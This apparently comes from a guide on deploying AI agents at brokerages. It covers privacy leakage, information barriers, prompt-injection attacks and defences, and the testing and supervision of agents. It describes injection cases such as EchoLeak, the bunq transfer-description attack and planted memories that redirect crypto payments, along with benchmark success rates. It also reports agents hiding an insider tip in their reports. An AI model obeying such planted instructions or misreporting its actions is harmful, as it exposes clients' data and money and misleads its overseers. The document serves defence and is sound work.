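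Adding private and shared memory helped GPT-5.6 Sol find the facts it needed, but also spread more information to the wrong people. Depending on the privacy instructions, 15% to 28% of the facts that a colleague shouldn't have known reached that colleague's agent without memory, compared with 36% to 50% with memory. The agents sent fewer improper messages with memory, but only because they could read the same information in the shared store.

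*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test of how such information gets into memory. The researchers planted private facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-finished loan application called "form". They then checked whether an agent opened the file during other work, and whether the facts ended up in its user's memory or somebody else's. Each user in the test had different privacy preferences, so an agent couldn't rely on a single list of private topics.

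Long conversations carry a similar risk. Sharma and colleagues had pairs of agents talk for one turn or six, and found up to three times as much leakage in the longer conversations. They tested fairly small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may be different in leading models. A brokerage can still avoid much of the risk by starting a new session for each client and keeping each client's memory separate.

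### What an agent's searches reveal

An agent can reveal a pending order before it sends anything to the market. Suppose a client wants to sell 200,000 shares in a small company. Her agent searches for the company's daily trading volume, the time needed to sell 200,000 shares, and recent buyers of large blocks. Anyone who can read these searches could guess that a large sale is coming and sell first. If that lowers the price by 10 cents a share, the client loses $20,000.

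The closest experiment concerns company documents rather than trading orders. For *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required an agent to combine a company's private files with web searches. A second model was given only the searches and tried to work out what was in the files. In one example, the agent searched twice for a supermarket's traffic growth in 2020, then ran a search on another topic that included the figure 15%. The second model could infer that the supermarket's traffic had grown by 15%.

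Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, revealed private information through its searches in 34% of chains. Training it only to answer more questions raised this to 52%, partly because it searched more. When the researchers also penalised it for leaks, the rate fell to 6.5%, with almost the same success at the task. The model trained with the penalty still searched more than the original, but it named the company in 17% of its searches instead of 43%.

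The observer in this experiment saw every search in order, but a real search company may not be able to tell one user's searches from another's. A firm can reduce the risk further by downloading prices and trading volumes for the whole market and having the agent search its own copy. The data provider then can't tell which company interests the client. Software can also remove client names and order sizes from web searches before the agent sends them.

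### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A financial firm that discovers an accidental leak may have to notify its customers, but it doesn't normally have to publish a technical account of how its agent caused the leak. Makers of office software often publish more, because their customers need to know whether a fault affects them. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat, an assistant in Microsoft 365, had been drawing on emails that companies had labelled confidential.

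Companies can set a policy that keeps labelled emails and documents out of Copilot. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the policy. The fault doesn't appear to have affected other folders. Customers first reported it on 21 January, which Fox News gave as its start date, but it may have begun earlier. Microsoft published an advisory (CW1226324) on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

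Microsoft said in a statement published by the radio station WFMD that the emails were in users' own folders and that the users had written them. Copilot therefore seems to have shown people their own messages. These accounts contain no evidence that an outsider or an unauthorised colleague received any of them.

The fault still matters to a firm that uses labels to keep deal documents away from AI systems. A banker's sent emails may contain the price of a takeover, and a summary of them is easy to paste into a message to someone else.

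Office365ITPros tested the policy after the fix by sending a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot withheld the content but disclosed that it had found an internal reference. This was harmless because the tester had written the email. But if an adviser asked about Heron and got the same answer about the deal team's folder, she would learn that the bank had something confidential on the company. An agent should give the same answer whether or not a restricted file exists.

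### Limiting what the agent can read

The simplest way to protect client A's email is to replace the database search with a tool that accepts her client number and returns only the dozen fields. The agent then can't read client B's file or client A's Social Security number.

Gupta and colleagues found that agents leaked much less in one type of task when they received the useful facts without the private details, along with notes on what was private. They consider this unrealistic as a general solution because someone must know in advance what the agent will need. A firm knows this for an annual review because it sends the same kind of email to thousands of clients. The agent's needs are harder to predict in open-ended research, so the firm may have to grant access one file at a time.

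Many office assistants inherit the permissions of the person using them. If the adviser can't open the deal folder, neither can her agent. This is much safer than running the agent from a system account that can read everything, but it still gives the agent more access than most tasks require. The adviser may have 200 clients, and her agent needs only one client's file to write this email. The firm can instead issue a temporary permission that covers only client A and expires when the task ends.

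An agent that inherits an employee's permissions also inherits any old mistakes in them. The employee may have had access to a folder for years without knowing that it exists, but her agent can find it in seconds.

Before the email is sent, software can then compare the recipient with the address on client A's file and block any attachment that contains another client's account number. FINRA lists scanning outgoing email for sensitive information among the effective practices it has seen at firms. These checks work well for exact matches but will miss a paraphrase, such as a reference to "your recent health news".

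A second model can look for paraphrases, but it may also remove facts the agent needs. The best filter that Gupta and colleagues tested cut the share of improper facts from 25% to about 6%, and reduced the share of necessary facts the agent kept from 97% to 78%. For an important email, the adviser can read the draft herself. She should check the recipients and look for anything client A wouldn't expect to see there.

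### Information barriers and inside information

The deal folder needs stronger protection than a client's file because it contains material nonpublic information (MNPI) about the takeover. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of such information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act imposes a similar duty on investment advisers. Both provisions predate AI agents, but a firm would find it hard to defend a policy that lets one agent read a deal folder and advise clients on shares of the companies involved.

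Banks usually meet this duty with an information barrier. The deal team works on the private side, and advisers and traders work on the public side. Compliance staff decide who may cross it and keep a record. An agent should also belong to one side, with its own credentials, memory, search index and logs. Otherwise, the deal team's agent could save a note about Heron that an adviser's agent later reads.

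The deal team and the advisers can use the same language model, because running a model doesn't change it. Sharing becomes unsafe if someone trains the model on the deal team's conversations, since it might then reproduce them for an adviser.

Barriers also protect a firm's right to trade. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a bank that trades in Heron while its deal team knows about the takeover has a defence if two conditions are met. The person who decided to trade must not have known about the takeover, and the bank must have had reasonable policies to prevent trading on inside information. The bank's defence would be much weaker if that person had relied on an agent that had read the deal folder.

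FINRA also recommends barriers around information on exchange-traded products, such as files that show how a fund is about to change its holdings. An agent that reads such a file could trade ahead of the fund.

In its 2027 oversight report, FINRA warned that employees might use MNPI to trade event contracts, a new type of product whose payout depends on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Almazora reported that some related products pay $1 if a company's revenue or another reported figure reaches a threshold. An agent with access to the company's unpublished accounts would already have that figure. A restricted list that covers only shares, bonds and options wouldn't stop the trade, so the firm should add these contracts to the list or bar its agents from trading them.

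### Terms for outside model and tool providers

A provider receives whatever is in the agent's context unless the firm runs the model on its own computers. The contract should cover training and retention separately, because a provider that promises not to train on the firm's data may still store it for weeks to investigate abuse. Business accounts often have stricter terms than consumer ones, so an employee who pastes a client's file into a personal account may give up protections the firm has paid for.

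A promise to delete data can also have exceptions. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their requests. Zero retention is safer for deal documents than a promise to delete them later.

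FINRA has described several useful practices for working with vendors. Some firms prohibit vendors from putting sensitive information into open-source AI tools and require them to return or destroy the firm's data when the contract ends. They also keep a list of the data each vendor can access, change unsuitable default settings, and assess the vendor's own suppliers. Assessing suppliers matters because a charting service, for example, might send a client's portfolio to another company's model without the adviser knowing.

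A customer who connects her own agent to her brokerage account has to check these terms herself, because the broker's contracts don't bind the AI company she has chosen.

### Notifying customers under Regulation S-P

Regulation S-P is the SEC's privacy rule for brokers, investment advisers and some other financial firms. It requires written policies to protect customer information. Amendments from 2024 also require firms to detect and respond to unauthorised access and to notify the people affected. The amendments have applied to larger firms since 3 December 2025 and to smaller ones since 3 June 2026, according to the compliance dates in FINRA's 2025 report.

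A firm must notify affected customers as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of learning that someone has, or probably has, accessed or used their sensitive information without authorisation. Its service providers must report a breach to the firm within 72 hours of learning about it. If a model provider discovers on 1 March that strangers have read client A's file, it must tell the broker by 4 March. If the broker first learns of the breach on 4 March, it must tell client A by 3 April at the latest.

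The rule can also apply when nobody has attacked the firm. If the agent emails client B's tax form to client A, client A has received information she had no authority to see. The firm can skip the notice if it investigates and reasonably concludes that the information hasn't caused, and isn't likely to cause, substantial harm or inconvenience. That conclusion might be reasonable if client A deletes the email unread, but it would be harder to defend if the agent had posted a Social Security number on a public website.

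### How much to log

Detailed logs help a firm investigate a leak, but they also create another copy of the information that could leak. FINRA suggests narrow access for agents, which limits what can leak, but it also suggests detailed logs of their activity, which may include prompts and outputs. If client A's agent opened eight other clients' files by mistake, a full log would contain copies of all eight files.

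Regulation S-P gives firms a strong reason to record which files an agent opens. If a firm can't identify whose information someone accessed, it generally has to notify everyone whose sensitive information was on the affected system. With a good log, the bank might have to write to only eight clients instead of all 3,000.

For each step, that log can record the time, the tool, the client number, the fields the agent read, the version of the file and the recipient of any message, without copying the files themselves. These entries are enough to show, for example, that the agent opened client B's file at 10:42 and emailed client A at 10:43. An investigator with permission can then look up the contents in the original database, if the firm keeps old versions.

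To show why the agent recommended holding Heron shares, the firm needs a record of the agent's full context, including any inside information it had read. The firm can store full contexts separately, encrypt them, and keep them for a shorter time where record-keeping rules allow. Passwords and Social Security numbers rarely help to explain a decision, so software can remove them before saving the context.

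The firm also has to control who can read the logs. A developer fixing a fault in the deal team's agent could learn about the takeover from an error report. Those logs should stay on the private side of the barrier, and the developer should work with invented data unless compliance staff approve access to the real data.

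## Protecting an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads

Narrow access and information barriers reduce what an agent can leak by accident. An outsider can still use the agent's remaining access against its user through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in an email, web page or payment reference that the agent will read.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

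When an agent summarises an email, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email all reach the model as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey the user rather than the email. But a model learns this preference from examples, and no software enforces it. Databases once had a similar weakness, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model has only one input, so they can't separate instructions from data inside the model.

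Suppose a customer asks her agent to summarise this week's emails about her shares, and one of them, sent by a stranger, contains hidden instructions. If the agent follows them and buys a little-traded share that the stranger owns, it acts beyond her intent. If it forwards her account statement, it discloses confidential information. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can therefore cause both of the risks that FINRA named, even if her request was clear.

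An attacker can also reach many victims with one text, without choosing a target. In its system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that an instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

To steal information, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data, also reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An agent that researches companies on the web but can't open the customer's account has none of her data to steal. If the agent can read her account and emails but can't contact anyone else, it has no direct way to send the attacker what it finds.

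An agent can leak confidential information in ways that are hard to notice. An email tool is an obvious channel, but a web search or the address of an image can also carry an account number to an outsider. An unauthorised trade requires only untrusted text and a tool that places orders. An attacker who already owns a share can profit when the agent buys it, without receiving any data.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three ingredients when the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and she didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the instructions. It could then place confidential information in a web address that her software would contact automatically. Microsoft had a filter for prompt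 injection, but the email got past it because it was worded like a message to a person. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and reported that no customers had been affected.

### A €0.02 transfer to a bank customer

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a more recent case at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In a test, Vissers and Van hamme sent €0.02 to an account and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for her recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed her a fake request to log in again.

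The request appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, so a customer would have had good reason to trust it. Reaching 1,000 customers this way would cost an attacker €20. The attack didn't require the assistant to have a tool for sending data out, because a deceived customer could hand over her own login details.

This was a controlled demonstration, and bunq has since fixed the flaw. The account comes from Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents and so has an interest in the problem seeming serious. Still, a broker could easily have the same weakness. Customers and firms tend to treat a transaction history as trusted data, but strangers write part of it, and even a read-only agent reads that part.

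### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

An agent with a memory may save an attacker's text and act on it much later. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan et al., 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that can manage cryptocurrency. The agent used the same memory for conversations on different platforms. The researchers sent it a message on the chat service Discord, and it saved the message as a genuine record of where to send money. When a user later requested a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

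A filter that checked only the later request would have found nothing suspicious. Patlan and colleagues also built a test with more than 150 blockchain tasks and found that models were considerably more vulnerable to planted memories than to ordinary prompt injection. Defensive instructions in the prompt did little to help, but training the model further worked better.

A developer can make it harder to attack an agent through false memories by giving each user a separate memory and recording who wrote each entry. Payment addresses shouldn't be in the agent's memory. If the wallet software takes them from a list the user maintains, a false memory can't change where the money goes.

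### How often attacks succeed

The benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) set the pattern for later tests. It pairs ordinary requests with attackers' goals and places the attacker's text in something the agent has to read. Its banking section has 144 pairs, made from 16 requests and nine goals. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send him as much money as possible. In its tests across all 629 pairs, including those on travel and office work, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal about 48% of the time when the attacker's text addressed both the model and its user by name.

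Current models resist most of these older attacks, so researchers now pay people to find new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools, including financial tools, than against agents that wrote code (4.8% compared with 2.5%).

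The participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But an attacker may not need a new attack for each model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One group of almost identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

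The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and its scenarios now include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the round in early 2026 to compare its models with competitors':

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
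| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These are one developer's measurements of its own products and its competitors'. OpenAI's tests ranked its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A broker choosing between these models would therefore rank them differently depending on which company's tests it used. Attacks typed directly by the user succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so a low rate for direct attacks is weak evidence of how well an agent resists instructions hidden in outside material.

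Results also vary with the agent's job. In a coding test, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5. When the models used a web browser without extra safeguards, the rates were 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. A firm that wants an agent to operate a broker's website should therefore look for browser results, even if the model did well elsewhere. It should also check results for the newest model, because Anthropic has released others since these tests, including Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

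### Why the number of attempts matters

A low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Even if each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 18%. A success rate reported without the number of attempts can therefore be misleading.

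Real attempts aren't independent, so the risk usually grows more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts in a test with especially strong attacks. The last column below shows the risk calculated from the one-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
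|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 rows come from the comparison by Anthropic, which used different attacks.

An agent may resist every attack in one situation and fall for many in another. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in 13. Finding the weak tasks is more useful to a firm than knowing the average, because the firm can then remove a tool from those tasks or require human approval.

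Developers have made considerable progress within a year. VentureBeat reported from a February 2026 system card that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. In a later test of the same kind, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, or 7%, with 200 attempts at each. The attacks may have differed between the tests, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

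An attacker who emails one customer 200 times risks being noticed. The attacker takes less risk by posting one text where 10,000 agents will read it. At a success rate of 0.2%, that text would compromise 20 agents on average. But agents that share a model and similar instructions tend to respond alike, so the actual number could be close to zero or in the thousands.

### Tests on financial agents

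Most of these tests cover office work, coding and shopping. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 financial scenarios, including loan approval, insurance, payments and securities trading. Each scenario has a working database, so the researchers could check whether an attack had changed any records or caused a forbidden action, without relying on the agent's answer. They identified 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and attacked each with eight techniques.

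| Model | Average success of one attack | Weaknesses that at least one of eight techniques exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86% |

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, but Sonnet 4.5 had fewer weaknesses that an attacker could exploit by switching techniques. The second measure is probably more useful to a bank, because an attacker who fails with one technique can try another.

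Only a quarter of the attacks in the test were prompt injections. Half were jailbreaks, in which a person tries to talk a model out of its rules, and the rest used tricks such as impersonating someone in authority. The results therefore measure how well a financial agent resists manipulation in general. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training, filters and separating instructions from data

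Model training protects an agent without any work by the firm that uses it. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, for example, the success rate of attacks in the coding test fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. Training makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it can't guarantee that a particular hidden instruction will fail.

An input filter examines text before it reaches the model and removes or blocks anything that resembles an instruction. Filters can do well against known attacks and then fail when the attacker rewords them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, showed this by giving a language model six rounds to improve each attack, using only information about which versions had worked. They tested ten defences on several models, with these results for GPT-4o mini:

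| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, an input filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI, an input filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a planned course of action | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

With no defence, the adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, but it let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones. The two filters also removed harmless text that the agent needed. A broker that installed one of them could make its agent much less useful and still not be safe. Another defence, Progent, limits which tools the agent may call for each task. With Progent, the adapted attack succeeded 7.7% of the time, and the share of tasks completed fell by at most seven percentage points.

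Filters were much less effective when the user's request was vague. When the user named the action and every detail, adapted attacks got past the PIGuard filter 17.3% of the time. The rate rose to 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever an outside document asked, such as everything on a to-do list. In the second case, an attacker can write the malicious instruction as one more item on the list, so it doesn't look out of place. "Buy ten shares of this fund" is therefore a safer request than "do what my accountant's email says".

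CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to protect an agent without having to recognise an attack. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the untrusted text and supplies only the values the program needs, such as the amount on a bill. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against security rules.

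Suppose a customer asks an agent with this design to pay her electricity bill. Text hidden in the bill can't add a step that emails her bank statements to a stranger, because the first model has already written the program without reading the bill. The text might still supply the wrong account number. A rule that money may go only to payees she has approved would stop the payment, but someone has to write that rule. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, and it doesn't cover false information that leads to a permitted action.

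In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. Those models were small and inexpensive, and may be worse at writing the program CaMeL requires. A firm should measure the loss with its own model and tasks before deciding to adopt CaMeL.

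A simpler version of the same idea makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks for a summary, the agent gets no tool for sending money. This cut the attacks' success rate in *AgentDojo* to 7.5%, but it couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the attack used the same tools as the user's task. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs a payment tool, which an attack could also use.

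Firms can also combine defences. Anthropic pairs a check on the text an agent reads with another that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a browser test with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, no attack got past both checks when they protected Opus 5. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. Even if the scenarios resembled real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, given no failures in 129 scenarios. The news site The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was therefore fairly optimistic. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

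### Trading tasks that can't avoid untrusted text

Some agents can do their work with almost no text from strangers. An agent that keeps a portfolio at 60% shares and 40% bonds needs only the customer's instruction, her holdings and current prices. The broker can supply these as numbers and leave out free-text fields such as payment descriptions. An agent that splits a large order into smaller ones or checks a position against a limit can work the same way.

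An agent that trades on news, follows social media, compares analysts' reports or answers clients' emails has to read what other people write. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, names news feeds and analysts' reports as places where attackers can plant misleading text. According to the survey, conventional keyword filters struggle to catch the harmful text because it has the same form as ordinary language.

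False news can also mislead a trading agent, and separating instructions from data can't prevent this. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The post contained no instruction, so a trading agent that sold because it believed a similar report would be doing its job.

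*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared false news with prompt injection. The main test agent used GPT-4o mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. An attack succeeded if it changed the decision or the number of shares. Prompt injections succeeded 14% of the time and false information 62%. Two short reports of serious misconduct by a company's executives changed the decision for every stock in every run. Without any attack, 150 repeated runs produced no changes, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

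The agent seemed to judge a report largely by how credible it looked. In one example, removing a reference to an official source cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the report still described the same event. The agent was better at checking which company a report concerned. When a report named a different company from the one the agent was trading, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time.

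Stronger models gave only limited protection. On the strongest attacks, GPT-4o mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 44% and GPT-5 in 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 0% of cases when the researchers marked the false text as adversarial, but in 46% when they put the same text at the top of the news feed without the mark. A broker that tests its agent with clearly labelled attacks could wrongly conclude that the agent is immune.

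Several simple remedies failed too. One of the strongest false reports was just as effective when up to 240 other headlines were added, although none of them contradicted it. When several agents debated the trade, the attack still succeeded 74.5% of the time. When one agent instead weighed the opinions of several analyst agents, the rate fell to 9%, but decisions took longer. In a separate test on five shares, the attack success rate was 70% for an agent with an aggressive trading policy and 28% for one with a conservative policy.

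In simulated trading, a successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power to one position. A single forced trade made little difference to the agent's results on average, because ordinary price movements mattered more. The danger is greater if thousands of agents read the same report and trade in the same direction within seconds. Wang and Saxena didn't simulate such a market, so it is uncertain how far prices would move.

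Checking a report against a source that doesn't rely on the same feed should help, although the researchers haven't tested this. Five websites that repeat one false post count as only one source. The check takes time, and an agent that waits for a company's own announcement may miss much of the price movement it was meant to profit from. A firm that accepts this delay could give a research agent access to the news but not to any account. The research agent would pass only a company name and a rating to a separate trading agent, which wouldn't read the article. Hidden instructions couldn't reach the trading agent this way, but a false rating could, so the firm would still need the order limits to contain the loss.

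## Testing, supervising and stopping an agent

Order limits and access restrictions reduce the damage an agent can do, but a firm also needs to know how often its agent fails. It can estimate this by testing the agent before release, then check the estimate by reviewing the agent's work. If the agent still fails badly, someone has to be able to stop it within minutes.

### What to test before release

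A firm can start by testing the tasks its agent will do most often, using a copy of its systems and invented customers. Software should score each run by comparing the final state of the account with the correct one, because the agent's own report may be wrong. If the task was to buy 41 shares at $48.20, the account should contain 41 more shares and $1,976.20 less cash, with no other changes. Checking for other changes catches an agent that completes its task but also does something extra.

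Ambiguous requests need different pass criteria. If a customer types "sell some of my Apple shares", the agent should pass if it asks how many and fail if it sells any without asking. The tests should also include clear requests, such as "sell 20 of my Apple shares", so that an agent can't pass by asking about everything.

To test whether an agent acts on stale data, the tester changes an account balance after the agent has read it but before it places an order. A careful agent reads the balance again. Stale data has caused losses in conventional trading. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight, a large US broker, used test data for a disaster recovery exercise one weekend in October 2011. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

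A tool can also complete an action but fail to send the agent a confirmation. In a test, the simulated broker accepts the order for 41 shares and then returns a timeout error. A careful agent checks the order's status before trying again, because a second order would bring the total to 82 shares. The firm can add a safeguard outside the model by giving each intended order a unique number and rejecting any second order with the same number.

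Finally, the tester can run a separate test for each step of a task, interrupting the agent after that step and restarting it with an empty context. The agent should look up its cash, holdings and open orders in the broker's records before it does anything else. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens, would have failed this test because after its restart it recovered its habits but not the state of its wallet.

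The test set should also cover conditions that have made agents fail elsewhere, such as instructions hidden in emails and targets they can't reach without breaking the rules. FINRA (2025) suggests testing privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

### How much a clean test record proves

Testers should repeat each task. A model's choices vary between runs, so one success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails a task a fifth of the time will pass a single test 80% of the time, but it will pass four in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

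Even a high success rate leaves plenty of room for errors over many tasks. If an agent is right 99% of the time and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes 100 of them without an error is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Real tasks aren't fully independent. If most errors involve one kind of request, such as transfers between retirement accounts, some customers will never see an error and others will see several.

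Suppose an agent completes 300 varied tests without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. This limit is called the 95% upper bound, and when no test fails, it is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The table shows what the bound would mean for an agent that does 2,000 tasks a day.

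| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2, or one every five days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a firm that releases its agent after 300 tests without a failure should be prepared for as many as 20 failures a day. One failure in those tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 32 failures a day.

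These figures also assume that the tests resemble the agent's real work. Running 300 different tasks is more informative than running ten tasks 30 times each. If developers fix the failures and rerun the same tests, a clean result may show only that they fixed those cases, so they need new tasks for the final test.

Running the agent alongside the staff who currently do the work can make the tests more realistic. The agent receives real requests, but the software records its orders and emails without sending them. A firm that handles 2,000 tasks a day could collect 4,000 tests in two days, though checking them takes much longer. Customers can't answer the agent's clarifying questions because they never receive them. After these tests, the firm can release the agent to a few customers with low limits.

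The firm should test the agent again whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions or the tools. A newer model can be worse at staying within its task, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What a useful log contains

A log should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent knew and did at each step.

| What the log records | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the standing instructions, word for word | Whether the agent misread a clear request or had to guess |
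| The data the agent read, with its source and time | Whether the agent acted on old or false information |
| Every tool call and its result, including rejected calls | Whether the agent tried to get around a limit |
| Every approval, with the approver's name and what the screen showed | What the person actually agreed to |
| The model version and its settings | Whether the fault began with an upgrade |

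Suppose a customer complains that her agent spent cash she needed for her mortgage. The log shows that the agent read her balance at 9:30 and placed its order at 10:15 without checking the balance again. The firm can fix this by having its software require a fresh balance before every order. Without the times in the log, the firm might have concluded that the agent had ignored her instruction to keep $5,000 in cash, and reworded the instruction, which wouldn't have fixed the problem.

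FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so firms should record the exact version.

The software around the model should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

### Why the model's explanation may be wrong

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is worth keeping because it often contains the wrong assumption that led to a mistake. But the model generates it the same way it generates the rest of its output, so it may not describe what actually determined the action. Reports that agents write afterwards can be even less reliable. In the rerun of the insider-trading experiment, agents that traded on the tip hid or misrepresented it about nine times out of ten.

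An investigator can get better evidence of why an agent acted by rerunning the task with one thing changed. Suppose an agent sold a fund and wrote that it wanted to reduce risk, but it had also read a false report that the fund's manager was under investigation. The investigator runs the task 20 times with the report in the agent's context and 20 times with only the report removed. If the agent sells in 18 runs with the report and two without it, the report probably caused the sale, even if the agent never mentioned it.

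This method requires the full context and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. If the agent took hundreds of steps, there may also be hundreds of possible causes to test. Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* lists supervision, testing and reviews after an incident among the tasks that become harder when an agent's reasoning is difficult to trace.

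### FINRA's supervision rule

FINRA's main rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision*, requires each broker-dealer to have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. The system and procedures must cover the firm's types of business and its "associated persons", who are broadly the people who work for it. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, and an agent isn't a person. But the trades an agent makes for the firm are part of the firm's business, and the firm keeps final responsibility for supervising them.

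A registered principal, meaning a supervisor who has qualified and registered with FINRA, must review all of the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. The rule permits a risk-based system, so no one has to study each of an agent's 2,000 trades. The system must give the firm enough information to concentrate on the areas with the most numerous and serious risks.

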